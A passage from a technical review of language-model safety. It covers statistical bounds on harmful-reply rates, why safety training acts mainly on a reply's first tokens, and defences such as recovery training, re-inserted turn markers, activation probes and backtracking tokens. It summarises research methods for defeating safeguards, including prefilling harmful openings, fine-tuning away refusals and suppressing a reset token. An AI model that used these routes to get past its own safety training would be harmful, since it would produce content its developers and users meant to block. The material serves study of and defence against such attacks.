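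Here $P_t$ and $Q_t$ are the two next-token distributions after the same prefix $y_{<t}$, and the average is over prefixes that the tested model writes. Total variation distance has no such formula, but we can bound it. A proof in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) switches from one model to the other a token at a time. Start with replies written entirely by $Q$, then let $P$ write the first token, then the first two, and so on. If the next-token distributions are never more than $\varepsilon$ apart, each switch changes the distribution of replies by at most $\varepsilon$. After $T$ switches,

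$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le T\varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the reply has 500 tokens, this guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.5. A deployed model could then give harmful replies 51% of the time even if the tested model did so 1% of the time.

We can improve the bound slightly by using the same random numbers to sample from both models. As long as the models have agreed so far, we can make them choose the same next token with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The distance is therefore at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$, or 0.39 in this example. This bound has the same form as LeCun's formula, with disagreements between the models in place of errors.

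A result called Pinsker's inequality gives another bound. If the KL divergence at each token is at most $\delta$, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\frac{T\delta}{2}}$$

which grows only with the square root of the length. How much this helps depends on how the models differ. Consider two invented cases with 500 tokens. In the first, each token is a choice between two words, and the models choose the first word 50% and 50.1% of the time. In the second, the tested model never writes a certain password, while the deployed one has a 0.1% chance of writing it at every token.

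| | Slightly different word choice | Rare password leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance per token | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.000002 | 0.001 |
| Bound from $T\varepsilon$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bound from KL divergence | 0.022 | 0.5 |
| Actual distance between replies | 0.018 | 0.39 |

In the first case, the bound of $T\varepsilon$ is almost 30 times too high, because the small shifts are hard to distinguish from chance. In the second, the differences add up, and 39% of the deployed model's replies contain the password. Harm is often more like the second case. Price and colleagues use a similar construction, in which two models behave identically until a rare escape, to prove that some differences take many queries to find.

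The bounds are also loose when large differences are rare, because they assume the worst case at every token. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider replies of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token. The formula above then gives a distance of at most 0.45. If the divergence is usually much smaller, so that the expected total is 0.01, Pinsker's inequality lowers this bound to 0.07. But the expected total depends on the prefixes that the model usually writes. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that this total can be close to zero even if the models differ greatly after some rare prefix, and an attacker might be able to steer the model to that prefix.

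Anyone who can read both models' probabilities can estimate the distance directly instead of relying on these bounds. Price and colleagues sample complete replies from one model, calculate how likely each reply is under both, and average $\max(0,\, 1-Q(y)/P(y))$. About 18,000 replies are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of how long the replies are. An error of 0.01 is still too large if the developer wants to keep harm below one reply in a thousand.

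### Treating a whole reply as one sample

The same approach works for harm itself. A tester can run the model on $N$ prompts drawn from ordinary use and have a judge label each finished reply harmful or harmless. Each trial is then like one toss of a biased coin. The tokens within a reply can depend on each other in any way, as long as the trials are independent.

If the true rate of harm is $p$, the chance of seeing no harmful replies is $(1-p)^N$. Ruling out every rate for which this chance is below 5% gives the 95% upper bound

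$$p \le 1-0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

This is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson method, which Wang and colleagues use to estimate vote shares. With no harmful replies in 1,000 trials, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is about 0.3%. At that rate, a service that produces ten million replies a day could still produce 30,000 harmful ones. To lower the bound to one harmful reply a day, the tester would need about 30 million trials with no harmful replies.

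A judge that misses some harm weakens the bound. If the judge catches 80% of harmful replies and flags none in a test of 1,000 replies, the bound rises from 0.3% to about 0.37%. This correction works only if the tester knows how often the judge misses harm. If the judge never recognises some kind of harm, the test gives no information about how common that kind is.

The bound also applies only to the mix of prompts in the test. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that always produces a harmful reply. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it. If the trick then spreads online and 1% of prompts use it, at least 1% of replies will be harmful, more than three times the bound, although the model hasn't changed.

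Testing a single prompt repeatedly avoids this problem for that prompt, but an attacker can also send the prompt repeatedly. If a prompt has a 0.3% chance of producing a harmful reply, someone who sends it 1,000 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The calculation above assumes that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. A tester who recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every reply, and stops when the result looks good, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Anytime-valid methods use wider intervals that are designed to hold at every point during the test, so the tester can stop at any time.

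Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, applies this idea to one prompt at a time. The developer sets a limit on the acceptable rate of invalid replies, which is called a chance constraint. A program generates replies, checks each with an automatic verifier and calculates the share that are invalid. After $n$ replies, the interval around this share extends in each direction by

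$$r_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\big)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of a wrong verdict. If the whole interval is below the limit, the program accepts the prompt and gives the user one more reply, which it doesn't check. If the whole interval is above the limit, or the program reaches its maximum number of replies, the user gets no answer.

The number of replies needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the limit, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. Mohandas tested the method on factual questions with a limit of 40% and at most 40 replies per prompt. The method accepted all the easy questions and rejected all the hard ones, many of which had no answer. However, the reported averages don't fit the formula. With $\delta$ at 0.05, a prompt needs at least 17 valid replies in a row to pass, but Mohandas reports an average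 of 9.3 replies for easy questions.

A 40% limit is also far too high for dangerous content. At a limit of 0.1%, the formula requires about 3.4 million valid replies in a row for one prompt, compared with about 3,000 under the fixed-size test. Most of the difference arises because the formula doesn't account for how little results vary when failures are rare. A better interval would need far fewer replies, but still too many to generate while a user waits.

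Anytime-valid methods can also work within a single reply, where the tokens are not independent. They track a score that starts at 1. Without real evidence, the score can't rise on average and has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses such a score to decide when a model has written enough. The method compares the probabilities that the full model and a deliberately weakened version give each token, and stops the reply once the full model's advantage has grown large enough.

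On school maths problems, the method stopped too early 8.3% of the time, within the 10% limit set for it. The guarantee covers only whether the model has written enough, not whether its answer is right, and 23% of the answers were wrong. The proof also assumes that the program's running estimates of the score's average and variance are accurate enough, which Shihab and colleagues checked only by experiment.

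### Guarantees averaged over prompts

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose how cautious a system should be. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) applied one such method to biographies and maths problems. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 20 replies to each prompt. GPT-4o rated its confidence in every claim, and the more capable GPT-5.4 labelled which claims were true. The system multiplies the confidence ratings within a reply and keeps the reply only if the product reaches a threshold. The system can also decline to answer, which always counts as a success.

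To choose the threshold, the method calculates a cautious estimate $H_i$ of the error rate among the replies that would pass for each of $n$ labelled prompts. It then takes the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{H_1 + \dots + H_n + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable error rate. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next prompt is a complete failure. The expected error rate on a new prompt is then at most $\alpha$, even if the confidence ratings are poor, although poor ratings make the system decline more often. The new prompt must come from the same source as the labelled ones, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who searches for prompts that fail.

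Guarantees against rare harm again require a lot of data. With $n$ labelled prompts, the limit $\alpha$ can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$, even if every labelled reply is correct. The biography experiment used 632 labelled prompts, so its lowest possible limit is about 0.16%. A limit of one in ten million would require about ten million labelled prompts.

The guarantee limits the average error rate across all prompts, so a system with a 1% limit could fail every time on a topic that makes up 1% of prompts. Declining to answer also lowers the average without making the remaining answers more reliable. If a system with a 10% limit declines half of all prompts, up to 20% of the answers it does give could be wrong. And because GPT-5.4 supplied the labels, the guarantee covers only the errors that GPT-5.4 would label as errors.

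## Why safety training acts mainly on the first tokens of a reply

Researchers can see what safety training changes by comparing a safety-trained model with its base model, which has had only pretraining. At each token position, they measure the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, which shows how far apart the distributions are. The gap is largest at the first few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this pattern shallow safety alignment.

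### What the first measurements found

Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models, on 330 harmful requests. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety-trained Gemma began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

The researchers then started the base models' replies with the opening words of a refusal and let the models write the rest. The table shows how often GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the finished reply the most harmful rating on a five-point scale.

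| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models could finish a refusal because they had learned from ordinary text, where people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they were asked. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by changing only the opening. Llama base model replies that began with these words were harmful 2.1% of the time, compared with 68.6% without a set opening. If a developer made the model start 96% of its replies this way and changed nothing else, the overall rate of harmful replies would fall to about 5% (0.96 × 2.1% + 0.04 × 68.6%). The safety-trained model's rate in this test was 0%.

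To find out where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer $h$ to each request and calculated, at every position $t$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_{t-1}) \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_{t-1})\big)$$

The safety-trained model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more at the first few tokens of a harmful answer than further in, where the two were close. The trained model therefore tends to continue a reply that already contains harmful text.

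Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same decline in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence per token falls from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later. Even 0.5 matters, because divergences add up over a reply. Five tokens at 1.8 contribute 9 in total, while the next 95 at 0.5 contribute 47.5. The change per token is therefore largest at the opening, but most of the total change in a reply of this length comes later.

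However, much of the later divergence may have little to do with safety, because KL divergence does not distinguish changes in style from changes in willingness to help with a crime. When Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model favoured more than the trained model did, they found mostly punctuation, formatting and common words.

### What the training objective rewards

In the example of the two openings, training on plain refusals lowers the chance of a complying opening but does not directly reduce the risk of harm after one. Examples in which a reply starts with harmful text and then refuses could reduce that risk, but Qi and colleagues note that people would not naturally write them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, so the reward could in principle penalise harm that follows a complying opening. This requires the model to produce such openings,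 and they become rarer as it learns to refuse from the start. If 1% of replies open by complying, 10,000 replies include about 100 examples to learn from. Once training has cut the rate to 0.01%, they include about one.

Human preference data may add to this. *Shallow Preference Signals*, a separate project by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the signal distinguishing a preferred answer from a rejected one is often concentrated in the early tokens.

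Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns the point about reinforcement learning into a theorem. Training minimises the expected harm of a reply plus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If we score each finished reply as 1 when harmful and 0 when safe, the expected harm is the risk $q_0$. Young shows that its gradient, which tells the training program how to adjust the network's parameters $\theta$, is a sum with one term for each position:

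$$\nabla_\theta\, q_0 = \sum_{t} E\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(q_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance measures whether the tokens that an adjustment makes more likely also lead to more harm. If every possible next token leaves the risk unchanged, the covariance is zero and that position contributes nothing to the training signal. So if the first $k$ tokens determine whether a reply is harmful, the tokens after them provide no training signal.

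Most replies are not settled that sharply, so Young also defines a graded measure, the harm information at position $t$:

$$I_t = E\big[(q_t - q_{t-1})^2\big]$$

These values add up to the variance of the final outcome. In the example of the two openings, the variance is about 0.0099, and the first token accounts for 0.0080 of it, or 81%. Later tokens account for the other 19%, about half of it because one in ten replies that open by complying turns out harmless, and the rest because one in a thousand that open by refusing turns out harmful.

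Young proves that a position with little harm information, $I_t$, can contribute only a small gradient. When the safety objective has a low weight, the KL divergence at each position is also at most proportional to $I_t$. Training should therefore change a model most in the critical windows where the outcome is decided, usually the opening for refusals. If this is right, more data or better optimisation would not change this unless the objective also changed.

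One recent experiment fits this prediction. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety alignment as shallow, citing work from 2024. It trains a model to assess the user's intent and state a decision before it answers. The trained model then diverges from the base model throughout the assessment, and diverges less after the decision. This is weak support for Young's explanation, because the training was designed to produce this pattern, but it shows that the effect of safety training can extend beyond the first few words.

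Young's calculation of where the KL divergence ends up treats each position as if it had separate parameters. A real network uses the same parameters at every position, so training that changes its predictions for the first token can also change those for the fiftieth, for better or worse.

### Why the rest of a refusal teaches the model little

Supervised fine-tuning needs a different explanation, because it trains the model to reproduce complete refusals and weights every token equally in the loss. One of Llama's refusals in Qi and colleagues' study was 325 tokens long, so more than 300 of its tokens came after the opening. Lyu and colleagues argue that the model learns little from those later tokens because the base model can already predict them.

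They begin with an assumption that they call autoregressive consistency. For any small number $\varepsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model is almost certain of every next token in the training text:

$$P_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t) > 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

The assumption covers both the refusals and the harmful answers in the training data.

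The argument then turns to the softmax, the standard formula that converts the network's scores into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, a small increase in its score raises that probability at a rate of

$$p\,(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.6$ the rate is 0.24, but at $p = 0.99$ it is only 0.0099. A confident softmax hardly responds to changes in the scores. Lyu and colleagues collect the rates for all pairs of tokens in a matrix $A$ and prove that its size satisfies

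$$\|A\|_F^2 < 2\varepsilon$$

where $\|A\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of its entries.

Training changes the parameters, which change the scores, which in turn change the probabilities. If $C$ limits how strongly the scores respond to the parameters, the chain rule of calculus limits the gradient of any late probability to $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. A late token's contribution to the gradient of the loss is then at most

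$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

which is close to zero when $\varepsilon$ is. The opening tokens have no such limit, because the base model does not expect a refusal.

This covers only the first update, and training takes many. Lyu and colleagues extend the result by induction. The first update barely changes the late predictions, so they remain almost as confident as before, which keeps the second update small there too, and so on. Their theorem concludes that after $K$ updates, at every position beyond $t_c$,

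$$\|P_{\text{trained}} - P_{\text{base}}\| \le \varepsilon_2$$

where $\varepsilon_2$ is a tolerance chosen in advance. This is the second half of their definition of shallow alignment. The first half requires the trained model to match the refusals closely at the opening, which they take as given.

The theorem also covers direct preference optimization, which shows the model a harmful answer to avoid as well as a refusal to copy. Once the harmful answer has begun, its later tokens are also predictable, so training does little to make them less likely.

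The proof also requires small updates. In effect, it applies only if the total change in the parameters stays below a limit, which is lower when the base model is less certain. With a tolerance of 0.01, the limit for a base model that gives late tokens a probability of 0.5 is about one-sixth of the limit for one that gives them 0.99.

### How certain the base model is

That difference matters because the measured probabilities are nearer 0.5. Lyu and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off around 0.5. They argue that this is high for ordinary language, where the same thing can be said in many ways, and present it as evidence for a softer version of their assumption.

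But the mathematical argument weakens sharply when the later tokens are less predictable. The rate $p(1-p)$ is highest when $p$ is 0.5, where the limit on $\|A\|_F^2$ becomes 1, which is too loose to rule anything out. The loss creates a similar problem because it pushes up each training token's score with a strength of $1-p$. Suppose a refusal has five opening tokens that the base model considers very unlikely, followed by 300 later ones. The opening pushes add up to about 5. If the later tokens each have a probability of 0.99, their pushes add up to 3, but at 0.5 they add up to 150 and could dominate the training.

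They would do so only if their pushes reinforced each other, and the pushes may cancel out instead. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives the gradient at a given prefix as the model's next-token distribution minus the distribution in the training data. Say the base model gives "help" and "assist" a probability of 0.5 each after "I cannot", and the training refusals use each word half the time. Half of the examples push towards "help" and the other half push equally hard towards "assist", so the average push is zero.

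A model can therefore be far from certain of the later tokens and still learn nothing from them, as long as it already continues refusals the way the training data do. This requirement is weaker than near-certainty, and the low harm rates of base models that start with a refusal make it plausible. It probably doesn't hold exactly, because a company's refusals have their own style. Learning that style would change later tokens too, which could explain some of the divergence that Bach and colleagues measured there. Checking the requirement would involve comparing whole distributions, but Lyu and colleagues report only the probability of the one token that came next.

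Bach and colleagues propose a different cause. Later tokens depend on more text, which they say dilutes the gradient, while the parameters that shape early tokens also affect every later prediction. This explanation would apply to any long text, however well the base model could predict it. Training on long passages of unfamiliar text could help distinguish the two explanations, because only the one based on predictability implies that the model should learn a lot from the later tokens in those passages.

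### Why fine-tuning can undo safety training quickly

Developers often train a finished model further on their own data, and this can remove its safety training within a few updates. This is partly because training pushes up the score of each token in the data with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. A safety-trained model gives the first token of an answer that complies with a harmful request a probability close to zero, so if the new data contain such answers, the push on that token has nearly its maximum strength. Safety training relied on these same first tokens.

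Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss, the gradient and the change in the model's predictions were all largest at the first few tokens of the reply.

Training on harmless data had a similar but smaller effect. Ten updates on a dataset of database queries raised the rate to 13.6%, and ten on conversation summaries raised it to 22.1%. After more than 600 updates the rates were 14.9% and 25.5%, so most of the increase came in the first ten updates. The first tokens again had the largest gradients. Earlier training had taught the model to open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples began directly with the answer. Qi and colleagues hypothesise that large corrections to these friendly openings also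 disrupt the refusal openings.

The same harmless datasets had little effect on Gemma, raising its rate from 1.8% to at most 2.8%. Gemma's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was a quarter of Llama's, so the difference may come from the training settings as much as from the model.

Qi and colleagues tested whether protecting the first tokens of a reply would prevent this damage. They added a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions at the first five tokens and a weak one for changing later predictions. After training on the harmful examples, Llama's rate of harmful replies was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalties. A weak penalty at every position left the rate at 86.2%, while a strong one lowered it to 0.5% but made the model much worse at learning some new tasks. After training on school maths problems, it solved 2.1% of them, compared with 41.7% after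 ordinary fine-tuning.

The penalty explains less of the improvement when the training data are harmless. Qi and colleagues had combined it with a slow start, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten updates. With the slow start alone, 3.8% of replies were harmful after training on conversation summaries, compared with 3.2% with both measures and 23.4% with neither. The slow start alone gave no protection against the harmful examples. Harmless data seem to cause damage mainly through a few oversized early updates, whereas harmful data continue to make the model more compliant even after a slow start.

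Huang and colleagues give a general formula for such changes. Let $S$ be the probability of a safe reply, and let $s(v)$ be the chance that a reply ends safely after the model adds token $v$ to a prefix. A small change in the model's predictions then changes $S$ by approximately

$$\Delta S \approx \sum_{\text{prefixes}} P(\text{prefix}) \sum_{v} s(v)\, \Delta P(v \mid \text{prefix})$$

They point out that short prefixes have higher probabilities, so changes to early tokens count for more. This is true of any single prefix, but the probabilities of all prefixes of a given length add up to one, so an early position matters more only if the choice of token there makes a larger difference to the outcome. Young's harm information also measures this difference.

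The same analysis predicts that uniform refusals are easier to undo. In its simplest version, fine-tuning on new data pulls the model away from its current safe behaviour with a force of

$$S \sum_{v} p_v^2$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ among replies that end safely. If every safe reply starts with the same word, the sum for the first token is 1. With ten equally likely first words, it is 0.1, and the pull is ten times weaker. Huang and colleagues varied the diversity of the training data and saw results consistent with this, although their derivation assumes that the way examples influence each other stays fairly stable during training. They also found that models that had lost their safe behaviour relearned it faster than they had first learned it. Fine-tuning had changed what the models wrote without erasing everything the safety training had taught them.

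### Whether left-to-right order is the cause

A model that writes from left to right always writes the first tokens of a reply first, so we can't tell whether those tokens matter because of their position or because the model writes them first. A diffusion language model separates the two. Its reply starts as a row of blanks, and at each step the network predicts all the missing tokens and keeps some of them, which can be anywhere in the reply.

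In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. In the safety-trained versions, the refusal words "sorry" and "can't" most often became the network's top choice within the first 8% of steps and the first 8% of positions.

Wang and colleagues varied only the position of the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help you." They fixed it at different places in a 128-token reply before the first step, and the base models filled in the rest. The table shows how often the finished reply to a harmful request was unsafe.

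| Where the sentence stood | LLaDA base | Dream base |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 86% | 66% |
| At the start | 8% | 11% |
| One-eighth of the way through | 17% | 25% |
| A quarter of the way through | 35% | 36% |
| Halfway through | 35% | 49% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 42% | 60% |

The refusal sentence was fixed equally early in every case, so the differences between its placements come from its position in the reply. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the refusal reduced harm wherever it stood. They call this shallow-step alignment, meaning that tokens fixed in the early steps strongly influence safety even if they are not at the start of the reply. That describes LLaDA well, but in Dream a refusal three-quarters of the way through the reply made little difference.

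A second experiment varied the step at which the program looked for a position where "sorry" or "can't" was the network's top choice and fixed that word in place. Doing this at the earliest steps reduced harm in the base models, but the benefit faded after about step 8. The test doesn't isolate timing completely, because the program used the first suitable position among the remaining blanks. By the later steps, the network may already have filled the opening of the reply, leaving only positions where a refusal has less influence. The study therefore gives evidence that both early positions and early steps matter, but it isolates the effect of position more cleanly.

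Wang and colleagues also found that unsafe replies often came close to being refusals. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies, a refusal word was the top choice at some step for one of the first 16 positions, but the model fixed such a word in place in only 4%. In safe replies, refusal words remained strong candidates for an average of 21 steps before the model fixed a token, compared with seven in unsafe ones.

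These results suggest that the opening can have special influence even without left-to-right order. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) explains that LLaDA has no causal masking, the rule that lets each position draw only on the text before it. A refusal still worked best at the start, probably because models learn from text by people, who usually refuse at the beginning and then write the rest to match. Dream is weaker evidence because its developers started from the weights of a left-to-right model, so it may have inherited the pattern.

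Early steps probably matter because a diffusion model, like any other language model, conditions its later choices on what it has already fixed. When a model writes from left to right, its earliest steps produce the first tokens, so both effects occur at the same few tokens.

The experiments show which tokens influence the outcome, but not where safety training changed these models. Lyu and colleagues' reasoning implies that the effect of safety training on diffusion models would be similarly concentrated, in the early steps. The missing words are easy to guess when most of a refusal is visible, so a model should learn most from nearly blank replies, which occur in those steps. Wang and colleagues did not measure this. They also did not study fine-tuning, so it remains open whether diffusion models lose their safety training as quickly as Llama did.

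## How a model can change course in the middle of a reply

A safety-trained model sometimes starts a reply badly, either by chance or because an attacker has supplied the opening words. Ordinary safety training does little to change the risk of harm after such an opening, which was 0.9 in the example of the two openings. If further training lowered that risk to 0.05 and changed nothing else, the total risk would fall from about 1% to 0.15%. The benefit would be larger if complying openings were more common. If one reply in ten opened by complying, the same training would reduce the total risk from 9% to 0.6%.

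### Training on replies that begin badly

Qi and colleagues created the examples that ordinary safety data lack. Each one combines a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$. Training then maximises

$$\log P(r \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_k)$$

so the model learns to refuse even after harmful text. The harmful tokens serve only as input, which means that the training does not directly make the model more likely to write them. In half of the cases the refusal came at the very start, and in the other half it followed 1 to 100 harmful tokens.

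Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples, mixed with ordinary requests to keep the model useful. Before this training, the model gave harmful replies 42.1% of the time after five tokens of harmful text and 57.0% after 40. Afterwards the rates were 2.8% and 4.5%, and its answers to ordinary requests were only slightly worse. A model can therefore learn recovery from a small amount of data, much as a driving program trained with DAgger learns to get back on the road.

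But the skill doesn't extend far beyond the training examples. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Gemma-2-9B that had received this kind of training. After 500 tokens of harmful text, it refused only 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The training was also easy to undo. Fifty updates on harmless data cut the refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

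The position of the harmful text matters too. Lyu and colleagues compared three ways to further train Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first used plain refusals, and the second used bad openings, as Qi and colleagues had done. For the third, they considered 32 positions within each refusal where harmful text might appear. They chose the position where the model most strongly favoured continuing the harmful text over returning to the refusal, and trained the model to recover from there. The table shows how often the model continued to produce harmful text after 50 tokens of it.

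| Training | Harmful text in mid-reply | Harmful text at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Bad openings | 22.3% | 9.0% |
| Worst of 32 positions | 3.4% | 11.0% |

After training on plain refusals, a model that had already begun to refuse was no safer than one that had begun with a bad opening. The most recent text had more effect than the refusal before it. Training on bad openings improved safety partway through a reply, but less than at the start.

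Training on the worst position gave similar results on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B when the harmful text came mid-reply. But when the harmful text came first, it did slightly worse on Gemma than training on bad openings (18.1% against 13.5%). Both methods were also weak against longer harmful text. They used 50-token passages in training, and when a reply began with 100 harmful tokens, Llama-2 continued harmfully about 21% of the time after either one. Lyu and colleagues do not present their method as a final defence.

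### Strengthening the later tokens

Bach and colleagues tried to finish what safety training had left incomplete at later positions. At each position in a harmful context, their method finds the 100 tokens that the base model favours most strongly relative to the safety-trained one, and penalises high scores for them. It also trains the model to copy a "teacher" whose scores are

$$1.2 \times \text{safety-trained score} - 0.2 \times \text{base score}$$

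The teacher exaggerates whatever safety training changed. If safety training lowered a token's score from 5 to 3, the teacher's score is 2.6.

This reduced the rate of harmful replies after a harmful opening in all four models tested, but by very different amounts. The rate fell from 23.0% to 0.5% for Llama-2-7B, from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Scores on general-knowledge questions changed by less than one percentage point.

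It isn't obvious why the method works, since most of the penalised tokens are punctuation, formatting and common words. Penalising them may make it harder for the model to continue in the base model's style, and so to continue the harmful answer. A related test supports the idea that the penalty has a direct effect. When Bach and colleagues applied a penalty during generation, without any training, the rate of harmful replies after a four-token opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. That version takes more computation because it runs the base model alongside the safety-trained one.

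### Repeating the marker that opens a reply

*Any-Depth Alignment* describes a way to trigger a refusal partway through a reply without retraining the model. A chat model receives a conversation as one text, in which special tokens mark the start of each turn. In safety training, refusals usually come directly after the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that inserting those tokens again in the middle of a harmful reply often makes the model refuse.

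The first method pauses generation at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It makes a temporary copy of the reply, adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system shows the refusal and stops the original reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original. Checking every 100 tokens means the model generates at most 20% more tokens.

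The effect was large even in a model with comparatively strong safety training. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text without the marker, but more than 95% of the time with it, even after 500 tokens. Refusal rates in several open models had fallen from almost 100% to below 10% after 25 harmful tokens.

The second method replaces the extra writing with a probe. The system adds the marker and runs the network once, and the probe uses the activations at the marker to classify the reply so far as harmful or harmless. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained the probe on 30,000 conversations, sampling the activations every 25 tokens. On new conversations, it was more than 99.5% accurate across several families of models, and consistently much more accurate than a probe on the last token written.

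The two probes also behaved differently as the reply grew. Immediately after the prompt, activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. Further into the reply, they separated clearly at the marker but overlapped even more at the last written token. This may be because the last token can be anything from a comma to half a word, and its activations mainly serve to predict the next one. Safety training, by contrast, has taught the network to choose between answering and refusing at the marker, which is always the same. By the middle of a reply, that choice can depend on the harmful text already written as well as the request.

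The table compares methods on Gemma-2-9B. The first column of results gives the range across four sets of harmful requests. The second shows refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words.

| Method | Refused after 500 harmful tokens | Refused harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Training on bad openings | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model if its reply was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
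| Repeating the marker | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Marker with probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The last two rows include only refusals triggered by the checks, so they can be lower than the model's own 14.0%. With the probe added, the model would still refuse those harmless questions on its own. On seven ordinary benchmarks, the probe interrupted at most 1.8% of replies.

The marker alone was less effective in models with weaker safety training, such as a small DeepSeek model, but the probe still detected nearly all the harmful text. These models' activations therefore contained information about harm even when the models did not refuse. After 1,000 further updates on harmless data, the probe still caught more than 99% of Gemma's harmful replies at 100 tokens, and after training on harmful data it caught about 90%.

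A check with the probe takes about 25 milliseconds however long the reply is, because the system reuses calculations it has already made. The probe requires access to the network's activations, so outside users of a commercial model can usually apply only the first method. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch either method off.

### Taking text back

These methods stop a harmful reply partway, but the harmful text already written stays in it. Researchers have also trained models to signal that earlier text should be deleted. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) adds a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model writes this token, the surrounding program discards the reply so far and shows the user only what follows.

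The discarded text stays in the input while the model writes its new reply, so the reset changes what the user sees but not the generation loop. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a more literal deletion. A classifier checks the first block of text, and if it finds harm, the program turns the affected positions back into blanks for the model to fill again.

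Zhang, Chi and colleagues trained their models in two stages. The first used supervised examples in which an unsafe start was followed by a reset and a safe reply. Llama-3-8B learned the format from these examples but used the reset token in only 0.2% of replies to the test requests. The second stage used pairs of replies to reward resetting after an unsafe start and penalise it after a safe one. The model then reset in 49.9% of replies, and 1.5% of its replies were unsafe, compared with about 5% for a model trained on the same data without resets.

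Only about 5% of replies would have been unsafe without these resets, so most of them were probably unnecessary. On the test requests, they delayed the first visible word by about a second and cut the rate of useful output by about 12%. On ordinary requests, the model almost never reset, so the effect on speed was negligible.

The benefit was greater when the researchers sampled replies at random instead of using greedy decoding. When they drew ten replies to each request, at least one was unsafe for 66% of requests without resets and 16% with them. Resets also reduced the success rate of attacks in which the attacker supplied a harmful opening, from 85.0% to 2.6%. An attack designed to suppress the reset token still succeeded 21% of the time, and one using long, elaborate prompts 37%. Zhang, Chi and colleagues conclude that their models are far from adequately protected against attack.

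Discarding a long reply is wasteful if only one sentence is a problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained models to output the type of violation and the number of tokens to remove. The program deletes that many tokens from the user's view, and the model continues the reply from there.

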